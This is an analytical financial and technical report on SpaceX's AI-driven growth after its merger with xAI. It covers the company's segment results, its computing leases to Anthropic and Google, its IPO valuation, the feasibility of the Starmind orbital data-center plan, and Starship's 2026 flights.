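Several later events support Bank of America's view. Cerebras priced its shares well above a range it had already raised, and within a month the stock had lost its gains. The ten largest IPOs lost a fifth of their value on average. The seven buyers in Anthropic's private placement make chips or memory, or run large data centers, so part of their $26 billion is likely to return to them as orders. Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX. Deals like these can make demand for AI computing look stronger than it would be from outside customers alone.

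In late June, Will Connolly, who helps run Goldman's share-sale business in the Americas, made the case for the wave. He argued that share sales were growing quickly even without SpaceX, and that companies needed money to build AI infrastructure at a time when stock prices were resilient and investors were willing to buy. His point about stock prices and investors became less convincing over the autumn. The companies' revenue growth is better evidence for the wave. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 15 times what it had been a year earlier, and SpaceX's third-quarter revenue rose 161%.

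Investors are paying for much more growth than that. The comparison below divides each company's value by its yearly revenue, using four times the latest quarter given above for SpaceX and Anthropic:

- SpaceX, late November: $1.68 trillion ÷ $58 billion ≈ 29
- Anthropic, offer price: $1.5 trillion ÷ $46 billion ≈ 33
- OpenAI, private target: $1.25 trillion ÷ $50 billion = 25

Anthropic's figure uses the April-to-June quarter, so its ratio is probably lower now. At such prices, buyers need years of fast growth followed by large profits, and OpenAI's shortfall shows how soon growth can disappoint. AI stocks fell in early December when the Wall Street Journal reported the shortfall.

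Both banks earn fees from these sales. Goldman was one of the two lead managers of Anthropic's IPO, and Bank of America's securities arm was among the other banks that ran it. Lisa Clyde, a senior banker at Bank of America, called the year's IPO wave "epic", according to 杨. The bank's warning deserves some extra weight because it ran against the bank's own business. So far, though, the evidence best fits Ritter's narrower complaint that many sellers asked too much for businesses that may still be sound.

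## How much of SpaceX is an AI business?

AI brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 and 52% in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the added AI revenue is rent that other AI developers, mainly Anthropic and Google, pay to use SpaceX's data centers on the ground. Starlink still earns most of the profit.

### The three businesses in 2025

SpaceX reports its results in three segments. Space sells rocket launches and develops Starship. Connectivity is mostly Starlink. AI combines the Grok models, the data centers and the social network X. The table gives SpaceX's 2025 results from its 1 June amendment, in billions of dollars.

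| Segment | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted EBITDA | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity | 11.4 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| AI | 3.2 | −6.4 | −1.2 | 12.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 20.7 |

AI was the smallest segment by revenue and by far the largest by spending:

- AI's share of revenue: 3.2 ÷ 18.7 = 17%
- AI's share of capital expenditure: 12.7 ÷ 20.7 = 61%

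In the first quarter of 2026, AI's share of SpaceX's revenue was still 17%, but its share of capital expenditure had risen to 76%, or $7.7 billion of $10.1 billion. The segment had spent less than half a billion dollars in all of 2023.

Even the 17% overstates how much SpaceX earned from AI, because it includes X's advertising and subscriptions. The segment's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $818 million. That was about a third less than Twitter alone brought in during the quarter before Musk bought it, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

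The Space segment lost money in 2025 because SpaceX spent $3.0 billion on Starship research and development. Without that spending, the segment would have had an operating profit of about $2.3 billion.

SpaceX could not pay for all this from its own earnings. Its operations generated $6.8 billion of cash in 2025, a third of what it spent on long-lived assets. Investors and lenders supplied a net $26.4 billion. In the first three months of 2026, the company's cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion. At that pace, it would have needed new money before the end of the year.

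### From an $8 billion profit to a $2.6 billion loss

The $8 billion profit in the early press reports was very likely the adjusted EBITDA of Space and Connectivity alone. Two steps lead from there to the operating loss of $2.6 billion in the S-1, and interest, tax and other items account for the rest of the net loss:

- Adjusted EBITDA of Space and Connectivity: $7.8 billion
- Operating profit of Space and Connectivity: $3.8 billion
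- Operating result with AI included: $3.8 billion − $6.4 billion = −$2.6 billion
- Net result: −$4.9 billion

The first drop, from $7.8 billion to $3.8 billion, is mostly depreciation, along with stock-based pay. Depreciation is a real expense for a satellite company because it must replace its satellites every few years.

The second step adds the losses of xAI and X, which entered SpaceX's 2025 accounts only after the February merger. The 2025 results a reporter heard about in January would therefore have excluded them.

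An outside estimate supports this reading. Before SpaceX published any accounts, the research firm PitchBook (2026) put the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $16 billion and its EBITDA at $7.5 billion, close to the revenue and "profit" in the press reports.

One leak got the loss right. While the S-1 was still confidential, the technology news site The Information reported that SpaceX lost nearly $5 billion in 2025 on revenue of more than $18.5 billion, according to the news summary *SpaceX posted nearly $5 billion loss in 2025, The Information reports*. Its figures included xAI.

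### How SpaceX presents itself to investors

SpaceX gave its industry code as 7370 (computer programming and data processing) on the cover of its registration. In the summary, it lists seven growth strategies for AI, three for Connectivity and two for Space, and says it wants to harness the Sun "to power a truth-seeking artificial intelligence". According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026), the company told investors that most of its value would come from AI, not rockets. By October it had renamed the AI segment "Super Intelligence".

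SpaceX says it put rockets and AI in one company to lower the cost of producing tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. The company with the lowest cost per token can train larger models and serve more customers. That cost depends on the model, the computer hardware and the energy. SpaceX expects to gain an advantage in hardware by making its own chips and in energy by putting computers in orbit, where sunlight is free, but it has neither advantage yet.

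SpaceX already has two data centers on the ground, Colossus and Colossus II, which together draw about one gigawatt. It brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. But the benchmark is for construction on empty land, and SpaceX built Colossus inside an existing factory.

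### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX told investors that it had found the largest "total addressable market" in human history, meaning the sales available to all the companies in a market. It put the total at $28.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia. That is close to the yearly output of the American economy.

| Part of the market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Space | $0.37 trillion | 1% |
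| Starlink broadband | $0.87 trillion | 3% |
| Starlink Mobile | $0.74 trillion | 3% |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $0.76 trillion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $0.6 trillion | 2% |
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |

AI makes up 93% of the total, and AI applications for businesses alone make up 80%. The figure for those applications is several times what the world spends on all information technology. It probably includes the value of work that people do now and that AI might take over. SpaceX is working with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, on a product for such work called Macrohard, which is meant to do office work on a computer the way an employee would.

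SpaceX's market estimate is largest for AI, but its 2025 AI revenue was about 0.01% of that estimate, compared with 0.7% for Connectivity and about 1% for Space. The orbital data centers would compete directly only for AI infrastructure, which is 8% of the total estimate, though cheap computing might also help SpaceX sell applications.

SpaceX based the market data in its prospectus on 41 named outside sources and its managers' own calculations. It asked readers not to give the figures "undue weight", which is good advice because the total depends heavily on one guess about how much office work AI will do and what businesses will pay for it.

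### What the IPO money is for

SpaceX listed AI computing infrastructure first in its summary of how it would use the IPO proceeds, followed by launch sites and rockets, larger satellite constellations, and general corporate purposes. It gave no amounts, so buyers could not tell how much would be spent on hardware in orbit and how much on data centers in Memphis.

From January to September 2026, SpaceX put about $40 billion of its $48 billion in capital expenditure into AI. Nearly all of that must have gone to computing on the ground, because its orbital data centers were still at the design stage.

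### Renting out Colossus

In May 2026, shortly before it published its S-1, SpaceX agreed to rent a large part of its computing capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. Anthropic can use about 325,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, in Colossus and Colossus II. It pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower fee for the first two months.

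$1.25 billion × 12 months = $15 billion a year.

That is more than the $11.4 billion that Starlink's segment brought in during 2025, and almost five times the AI segment's revenue that year. SpaceX will earn it with computers in ordinary buildings that run on grid power and generators. The contract shows that other companies will pay a great deal for SpaceX's computing capacity, but it is not evidence that computing in orbit would be profitable.

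After the first three months, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end the three-year agreement with 90 days' notice. If it runs to the end, the full monthly fees from July 2026 onward would total about $44 billion, but at any moment SpaceX can count on only about three months of them, or $3.75 billion. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* reports that Musk later described the deal as in effect a shorter lease that both sides could cancel, and it concludes that investors should not treat the full value as guaranteed.

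The exit option helps both companies. SpaceX can take the chips back if Grok needs them. Anthropic can leave when its own data centers are ready, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower price once newer chips make these less attractive.

On 5 June, a week before its shares began trading, SpaceX disclosed a second large contract. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in total. In return, Google would get about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. According to Virginia Business, Google could cancel immediately or take fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX missed both the 30 September delivery deadline and a one-month grace period.

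Google pays much more for each chip:

- Anthropic: $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 = about $3,800 per GPU per month
- Google: $0.92 billion ÷ 110,000 = about $8,400 per GPU per month

Google may be getting newer and faster chips, or more memory and other equipment per chip. Anthropic may also have received a volume discount. The two contracts together are worth $26 billion a year, well above SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

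SpaceX reported a backlog of $47.5 billion in agreed but undelivered sales at the end of June, according to the broker XTB. The remaining fees from its contracts with Anthropic and Google alone would come to about $74 billion, so SpaceX cannot have counted both contracts in full, very likely because customers can cancel.

### Results since the listing

SpaceX has published quarterly results twice as a public company. The table shows how quickly its AI segment grew, in billions of dollars.

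| Period | Total revenue | AI revenue | Total operating result | AI operating result | Total capital expenditure | AI capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 18.7 | 3.2 (17%) | −2.6 | −6.4 | 20.7 | 12.7 (61%) |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 0.8 (17%) | −1.9 | −2.5 | 10.1 | 7.7 (76%) |
| April–June 2026 | 7.8 | 2.6 (33%) | −0.1 | −1.3 | 18.4 | 15.8 (86%) |
| July–September 2026 | 14.6 | 7.6 (52%) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 16.4 (84%) |

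Second-quarter revenue, reported on 4 August, was up 92% from a year earlier and well above the $6.93 billion that analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). But spending was also much higher than expected. Analysts had forecast $48.7 billion of capital expenditure, while Fortune (2026) calculated that spending at the second quarter's rate would reach $73.5 billion over a year. Patra and Kapadia (2026) reported in S&P Global's *SpaceX postQ* that analysts then raised their forecasts of both earnings and spending.

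SpaceX got 19.5% of its revenue that quarter, or about $1.5 billion, from a customer it identified only as "Customer B". The Next Web took Customer B to be Anthropic, which fits the contract. If so, Anthropic accounted for almost 60% of the AI segment's revenue while still paying the reduced fee.

In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.56 billion, exceeding the $5.25 billion from Connectivity, which includes Starlink, and the $1.77 billion from Space, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Advertising made up only $538 million of the AI total, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026). SpaceX attributed the growth in AI revenue mainly to new cloud contracts, wider use of Grok and its purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. SpaceX had secured an option in April to buy Cursor for $60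 billion in shares.

If Anthropic paid its full three-month fee of $3.75 billion, it supplied about half of the AI segment's revenue and a quarter of SpaceX's total revenue. Google's full fee started in October, so it should add to fourth-quarter revenue. Reflection AI, another AI model developer, is a third customer. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, describes SpaceX's AI business as "closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's". Grok has so far been less prominent than OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models.

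SpaceX's profit is split very differently from its revenue. The AI segment had its first operating profit since the listing, $431 million, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). Connectivity earned $2.37 billion, or 85% of the company's operating profit, and Space roughly broke even. Operating profit was about 6% of revenue in AI and 45% in Connectivity.

Starlink's average revenue per subscriber fell from $99 a month in 2023 to $66 in early 2026 as Starlink expanded into poorer countries and sold cheaper plans. It added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts had expected. So far, subscriber growth has more than made up for lower prices.

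Third-quarter net income was $4.4 billion, $1.6 billion more than operating profit. The difference must come from outside the main business, such as interest on the IPO cash, gains on investments or a tax benefit, so operating profit is the better measure of how the company is doing. SpaceX's accounts also show net income of $791 million for 2024, even with xAI and X included, although *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) described the third-quarter profit as the company's first ever.

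### Why a profitable quarter can still use up cash

SpaceX reported a profit in a quarter when it spent $5 billion more on long-lived assets than it received in revenue. This was possible because accounting rules spread a data center's cost over the years the company expects to use it, so heavy spending reduces profit in later years.

Suppose the $16.4 billion that SpaceX spent on AI in the third quarter buys equipment that lasts five years on average. Then

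$16.4 billion ÷ 20 quarters = $0.8 billion of extra cost per quarter.

That is almost twice the AI segment's operating profit for the quarter. SpaceX needs rental income from the new equipment just to keep its current profit, and it needs more if the chips go out of date sooner.

Spending is about to rise again. Boucher (2026) reported in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told analysts to expect $35 billion to $40 billion of capital expenditure in the fourth quarter. That would bring the 2026 total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, about four times the 2025 figure and roughly equal to what SpaceX received from its IPO.

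The company can afford this for a while. It had $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and has since had a profitable quarter. It has also borrowed $25 billion in its first bond issue. Before the third-quarter results, analysts expected yearly capital expenditure to reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut. The debt forecast probably covers everything the company will owe, including unpaid bills as well as loans, because the $50.7 billion is close to SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025.

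Several investment professionals welcomed the quarter. Will Rhind of the fund company GraniteShares told Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, that the computing contracts were "turning into revenue faster than a lot of people thought". GraniteShares sells a fund that doubles the daily movements of SpaceX's stock, so it gains from interest in SpaceX. Paul Golding, an analyst at Macquarie, whose investment bank helped sell the IPO, praised SpaceX's scale and its position in AI computing.

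Rhind is right, but it is unclear how long the revenue will last. The analyst Craig Moffett argued in October that the AI boom ultimately needs customers outside the technology industry. SpaceX's known large tenants are all AI developers. Anthropic and Reflection AI depend at least partly on investors' money to pay their bills. If that money became scarce, SpaceX could lose tenants just as its new data centers opened.

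### What the price assumes about AI

In the spring, when SpaceX was seeking a value of about $1.75 trillion, its latest full year of revenue was 2025:

$1.75 trillion ÷ $18.67 billion ≈ 94.

Buyers were paying $94 for each dollar of yearly revenue. According to Axios, about 200 companies in the S&P 500 had more revenue than SpaceX that year, and Tesla had five times as much. By late November the ratio of price to revenue had fallen to about 29, based on the latest quarter, because revenue had roughly tripled while the company's value had changed little. Without the AI segment, the ratio would be about 60, so the drop depends heavily on contracts that customers can cancel.

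Analysts disagree more about how to value SpaceX's AI business than about whether it matters to the price. PitchBook's first study of SpaceX excluded AI and forecast 2040 revenue of $150 billion and EBITDA of $95 billion from rockets and Starlink. The IPO price valued the company at almost 12 times that 2040 revenue. Either buyers were far more optimistic than PitchBook about rockets and Starlink, or they were paying for AI.

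After the listing, PitchBook (2026) estimated that AI infrastructure would become the largest of SpaceX's three businesses by revenue in 2026, sooner than it had expected. The IPO price of $135 was still above PitchBook's valuation range for the company, which included AI.

The February merger offers a rough way to estimate how much of SpaceX's IPO value came from AI. It valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion, which made AI 20% of the total. If the rest was still worth $1 trillion in June, AI accounted for $780 billion of the $1.78 trillion IPO value, or 44%. If the rest was worth $800 billion, the value investors gave SpaceX in an earlier sale of existing shares, AI accounted for 55%. These estimates are loose because Musk controlled both sides of the merger, the older businesses may have gained value by June, and the $1 trillion may already have included some hope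 for computing in orbit.

Either estimate is large for a segment that had lost $6.4 billion the year before. Musk has made an even larger forecast, that SpaceX will reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030. Revenue would have to double every year for four years to get there from the third quarter's annual rate of $58 billion.

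## What does SpaceX plan to put in orbit, and why?

SpaceX wants to run AI on satellites because it expects data centers to need more electricity than power companies can deliver. Its first design, AI1, would carry about one rack of processors between two large solar wings. The company aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year, which would take about 830,000 satellites and 10,000 Starship flights each year. Starship had flown four times in 2026 by mid-November, and two of those flights put a total of 52 satellites into orbit.

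### The company's case

SpaceX argues in its prospectus that demand for AI computing is outgrowing the power supply, as Musk did when he announced the merger with xAI. It notes that American electricity generation grew by only 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, while China's grew about twice as fast over those last two years. *Starmind*, SpaceX's web page for the satellites, also lists land and cooling as in short supply on the ground.

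SpaceX says a solar panel in orbit can generate more than five times as much energy per square meter as one on Earth, because it works at all hours, sits above the atmosphere, and always faces the Sun. SpaceX also tells investors that the Sun contains about 99.8% of the solar system's energy. That figure appears to be the Sun's share of the solar system's mass, and it is irrelevant to where to put a data center.

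SpaceX also argues that it could get AI chips running sooner in orbit. Chips earn the most while they are new, so a company that can switch them on at once has an advantage over rivals waiting for a grid connection. On an earnings call in August, finance chief Bret Johnsen said the company's new computing equipment on the ground was paying for itself in less than a year (SpaceX, 2026). At that rate, a six-month wait for electricity would forfeit earnings worth at least half the equipment's cost.

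SpaceX says only it can put AI data centers in orbit at scale any time soon, because it already builds rockets, satellites and data centers and runs Starlink. It considers mass production, network operations and laser links between satellites the hardest part, and says it has already solved them. Starlink is good evidence of those skills, but weaker evidence that SpaceX can keep a full rack of AI processors running in orbit, which no Starlink satellite has to do.

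### How the premises hold up

SpaceX's main electricity figure is correct. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 4.12 trillion kilowatt-hours of generation in 2008 and 4.18 trillion in 2023, growth of 0.1% a year. But those years are poor evidence of how fast the country can build power plants, because demand was also flat and power companies rarely build plants for customers they do not expect.

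Demand for electricity is now rising. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Grid connections are also slow. The laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that the typical power plant that opened in 2023 had asked to join the grid nearly five years earlier. SpaceX is therefore right that developers struggle to find power where and when they want it, but China's faster growth suggests that the shortage comes from grids, permits and equipment, and that a country can do a lot to ease it on the ground.

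The complaint about water can be valid in a town with a small aquifer, but it isn't true of the country as a whole. The laboratory estimated that American data centers directly used about 66 billion liters of water in 2023. The United States withdraws roughly 1.2 trillion liters a day from its rivers, lakes and aquifers, according to the US Geological Survey, so a year of data-center use equals little more than an hour of national withdrawals.

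The solar claim survives a rough check. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter. Manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 watts per square meter, and American solar farms produce about a quarter of their rated output, averaged over day, night and weather. For panels of equal efficiency:

- Orbit, in constant sunlight: 1,361 watts per square meter
- American solar farm: 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 watts per square meter
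- Ratio: 1,361 ÷ 250 ≈ 5.4

The advantage of solar panels in orbit is smaller when compared with panels in a desert and larger when compared with panels in a cloudy country. But energy per square meter matters most where area is scarce, and on the ground a developer can often buy more panels and batteries. SpaceX has to launch every panel it uses in orbit, and whether five times the energy makes up for that depends on cost.

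SpaceX's own plans also weaken the argument for the next few years. Musk told analysts in August that the company would have more than 2 gigawatts of computing on the ground by the end of 2026, and perhaps closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 by the end of 2027. A company that expects to add at least 3 gigawatts on the ground in one year has not run out of sites with power. Orbit would not obviously be quicker either, since SpaceX opened the first part of each Memphis data center within about four months.

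The argument is stronger at the scale SpaceX eventually plans. American power plants produce about 480 gigawatts on average, so 3% growth adds about 14 gigawatts a year. Adding 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year would take about seven times as much. If the world ever wants that much, the United States could not power it at anything close to its present rate of building. SpaceX is asking investors to believe in both the satellites and that level of demand, which is far beyond anything its customers have ordered.

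### AI1, part by part

Musk presented AI1 on 8 June in a 30-minute video on X, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) reported. He showed a rendering of the satellite with specifications. SpaceX priced its shares three days later, and TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026) called the presentation as much an IPO pitch as a technical roadmap. Soon afterwards, Musk confirmed that SpaceX had filed a trademark for "Starmind", the constellation's name, according to Notebookcheck's *SpaceX names its AI Orbital Data Center satellite constellation*.

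Unfolded, AI1 would be 20 meters tall and 70 meters across, slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8. Most of that width is solar panels, with one array on each side of a central platform that holds the computers. SpaceX plans to fly the satellites about 600 kilometers up in sun-synchronous orbit. It is adapting the arrays and much of the cooling system from its new Starlink V3 satellites.

Nearly all the electricity the processors use turns into heat. Pumps would circulate a liquid to carry that heat to as much as 110 square meters of fold-out radiators. The design includes spare pumping loops so that one failed pump does not stop the computers. It also includes shielding against micrometeoroids, which could puncture a pipe. SpaceX has not named the liquid, but TechSpot thinks ammonia is more likely than water.

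SpaceX can swap the processor module for another maker's between batches of satellites. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* describes this as a way to let different chipmakers supply the satellites. Musk compared an AI1 satellite's power draw to that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of AI processors rated at 140 kilowatts. Each satellite therefore does the job of one cabinet, while a data center on the ground may have thousands.

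Lasers connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, which passes the results to the ground. AI1 therefore doesn't need the large antennas that a Starlink satellite uses to reach customers' dishes. Ian Dahl, a SpaceX engineer, said this makes AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite. The electronics may be simpler, but AI1's solar arrays, batteries and radiators have to support a payload that uses much more power.

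SpaceX gives no weight for AI1, but it does give a ratio of 70 kilowatts per ton:

- If the 70 refers to average power: 120 ÷ 70 = 1.7 tons
- If it refers to peak power: 150 ÷ 70 = 2.1 tons

Either figure would be very light for a server rack with its own power and cooling systems. The ratio is well below the 100 kilowatts per ton in Musk's February calculation and the "over 100" in the prospectus.

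### 120 kilowatts or 150?

The AI1 satellite's computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average and up to 150 at peak, because an AI processor's power use varies with its workload. Press reports use both figures to describe the satellite, but the average is better for calculating a constellation's total capacity.

These numbers may already be out of date. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that on 16 July Musk raised the average to about 160 kilowatts and the peak to about 250, with batteries helping to cover the peak. Musk explained that processors answering requests around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power, which fits the new figures (160 is 64% of 250). The extra power would let each satellite carry a Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs.

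Musk's description of the Starmind satellite in August as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer" supports this. But SpaceX's Starmind page gives both 150 and 120 kilowatts, so the calculations below use 120 unless otherwise noted.

Musk added that SpaceX would also use the redesigned computer on the ground, because it would be simpler, cheaper and more effective than a standard rack. If he is right, the redesign lowers the cost of data centers both on the ground and in orbit, so it gives orbit no particular advantage.

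### Why the satellites would answer requests

SpaceX's example of what the satellites would do is inference, or answering users' requests. One rack per satellite suits that work because a request can go to any satellite that holds a copy of the model, and a typed question and its answer contain very little data. If a satellite fails, SpaceX plans to use the software that already manages Starlink traffic to send its requests to other satellites.

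Training a large model is harder to spread across satellites because tens of thousands of processors work on the same model and must constantly exchange partial results. Processors in Memphis do this over short cables, but in orbit they would have to use lasers between thousands of moving satellites. The roughly 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would fill about 4,500 satellites at 72 GPUs each.

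Inference is still a large market, and SpaceX expects it to grow as models reason longer about each answer and carry out more tasks on their own. The limitation matters mainly because Starmind could not replace Colossus. SpaceX would still need big data centers on the ground to train Grok, and power to run them.

### A schedule that moved forward

In the prospectus, SpaceX said it expected to begin deploying compute satellites "as early as 2028". People who attended its investor presentations said the company was aiming for late 2027, according to Quartz (2026). CNA's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests* (2026) described what would fly by then as tests.

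Musk then gave the earlier year in public, saying on 4 August that launches would start in 2027 and that Starmind was not "some sort of far-future, distant thing". Johnsen repeated the year at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, as Griessel reported, and said SpaceX intended to scale up further in 2028 as it carried out the orbital plan.

These dates are compatible if SpaceX launches a few test satellites in late 2027 and starts regular deployment in 2028. Its production schedule fits that sequence. SpaceX is building a plant called Gigasat in Bastrop, Texas, with room for up to 11 million square feet of manufacturing. It hopes to begin producing satellites there by the thousand "as soon as late 2027", and Musk expects meaningful output by the end of that year. Any satellites that fly in 2027 would therefore be among the first made there, unless SpaceX builds them elsewhere.

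None of these dates is for reaching a gigawatt in orbit. The first gigawatt would take about 8,300 satellites. SpaceX took seven years to build up its Starlink network, which had 10,200 operating satellites at the end of June.

### Terafab and the supply of chips

SpaceX names AI chips as one of the constraints it must overcome to put gigawatts of computing in orbit. Suppose it launched 100 gigawatts a year in satellites of 160 kilowatts, each with 72 GPUs:

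100 gigawatts ÷ 160 kilowatts = 625,000 satellites  
625,000 × 72 = 45 million GPUs a year

That is almost 140 times the number that Anthropic rents. To help meet this need, SpaceX announced Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla, in March 2026. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, ten times what the 100-gigawatt satellite plan needs. SpaceX also wants Terafab to design chips for conditions in space, including radiation.

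When SpaceX sold its shares, it had agreed with Tesla on a "general framework" for Terafab, but the two companies had not settled any specific project, timetable or budget. Johnsen said in June that the first satellites would use Nvidia chips and later versions would use Terafab's.

Nvidia's role has grown since then. On its Starmind page SpaceX calls itself "AI chip vendor agnostic", but in August Musk announced that the company would build exclusively on Nvidia because Vera Rubin was the best design. *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (Hively, 2026) reported later that month that the satellites would use Nvidia chips. Nvidia unveiled its space version of Vera Rubin on 1 December, according to Jewett's report on the announcement. Using Nvidia's chips makes a 2027 launch more believable, since SpaceX does not have to wait for a chip factory. It also leaves SpaceX dependent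 on the same supplier as most of its rivals, so any cost advantage from making its own chips is further off.

### The arithmetic of 100 gigawatts

SpaceX repeated Musk's February target of 100 gigawatts a year in the prospectus. At 100 kilowatts per ton, or 100 watts per kilogram, that again means about one million tons to orbit annually, on "thousands of launches". The rest follows by division:
- Starship flights: 1,000,000 tons ÷ 100 tons = 10,000 a year, or 27 a day
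- Satellites: 100 gigawatts ÷ 120 kilowatts = about 830,000 a year
- Compared with everything SpaceX had launched by March 2026: 1,000,000 ÷ 7,400 tons = 135 times as much, every year

Twenty-seven flights a day means one every 53 minutes. SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches in total when it filed the prospectus. It hopes future versions of Starship will carry twice as much, which would halve the number of flights to 5,000 a year.

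The numbers are worse for AI1 as SpaceX has described it. The next table compares the power density in the prospectus with the one on the Starmind page. It treats the Starmind figure as average power, which is the more favorable reading.

| For 100 gigawatts a year | At 100 kilowatts per ton (prospectus) | At 70 kilowatts per ton (AI1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass to orbit | 1 million tons | 1.43 million tons |
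| Flights of 100 tons | 10,000 (27 a day) | 14,300 (39 a day) |
| Mass of a 120-kilowatt satellite | 1.2 tons | 1.7 tons |
| Satellites per flight | 83 | 58 |

If the 70 kilowatts refers to peak power, the plan needs about 49 flights a day. AI1 is a first design, and later ones may well weigh less per kilowatt. But SpaceX has to increase AI1's power per unit of mass by more than 40% just to reach the level its target assumes.

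Starship may also carry less than 100 tons on these flights, because sun-synchronous satellites need a near-polar orbit. A rocket heading for that orbit doesn't get the push from the Earth's rotation that an eastbound rocket gets, so it has to burn more fuel or carry less.

At its target of 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would also use up its FCC authorization for one million satellites in a little over 14 months, because a million satellites of 120 kilowatts each add up to 120 gigawatts. If each satellite lasted five years, the constellation would level off at more than four million. SpaceX refers in the prospectus to "potentially millions of satellites".

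To make 830,000 satellites a year, SpaceX would have to finish about 2,300 a day. The company says it will be the first to make satellites on the scale of the car industry. The comparison is fair, since Tesla delivers about twice as many cars a year, but satellites also have to survive a rocket launch and then run for years without repairs.

SpaceX's current rockets carry far too little to put a million tons in orbit each year. Musk told analysts that Falcon rockets carry roughly 2,500 tons a year. In the first half of 2026 they carried 1,041 tons on 78 launches, or about 13 tons each, so a million tons would take about 75,000 launches. Musk expects Starship to carry well over a million tons a year, and "probably ultimately 10 million".

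### Starship's record so far

Starship only began delivering working satellites to orbit in late September. It has two stages: a booster called Super Heavy, which lifts the rocket off the ground, and an upper stage called Ship, which carries the cargo to orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower so it can refuel and fly them again quickly.

| Flight | Date (2026) | Path | Result |
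|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | May | Suborbital | First flight of the larger Version 3 |
| 13 | 24 July | Suborbital | Released Starlink V3 satellites for a short test |
| 14 | 28 September | Nearly two orbits | Put 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit |
| 15 | 13–14 November | 14 orbits | Put 26 more into orbit; the tower caught Ship |

Starship released the Flight 13 satellites on a suborbital path, so they could not stay up. SpaceX had a few minutes to test them, and its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company connected every satellite through every laser link. Boyle (2026) reported in *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* that some of the booster's engines failed to relight on the way down, which made its splashdown harder than planned.

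Flight 14 was the first Starship flight to reach orbit. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the flight was shorter than SpaceX had planned but still delivered its satellites. SpaceX had told investors to expect Starship's first delivery to orbit in the second half of 2026, and it met that schedule.

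SpaceX hoped to catch both stages on Flight 15, but it called off the booster catch and brought the booster down in the Gulf of Mexico about six and a half minutes after launch, according to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. Boyle (2026), in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*, reports that an onboard system had detected a fuel-system alarm. The upper stage, Ship, reached an orbit about 275 kilometers up and released its satellites. After 22 and a half hours, it flew back over the Texas coast, relit three engines, flipped upright and was caught by the launch tower's arms. SpaceX had never caught this stage before, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026).

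The catch is important for Starmind because SpaceX cannot build 10,000 upper stages a year and throw them away. But SpaceX must also be able to fly a caught stage again. By mid-November it had caught three boosters of an older version and reflown two of them. It had not caught a Version 3 booster, and it had never flown an upper stage twice. Its engineers were still examining how well Ship's heat shield had survived re-entry. The heat shield's condition will largely determine how much work each Ship needs between flights.

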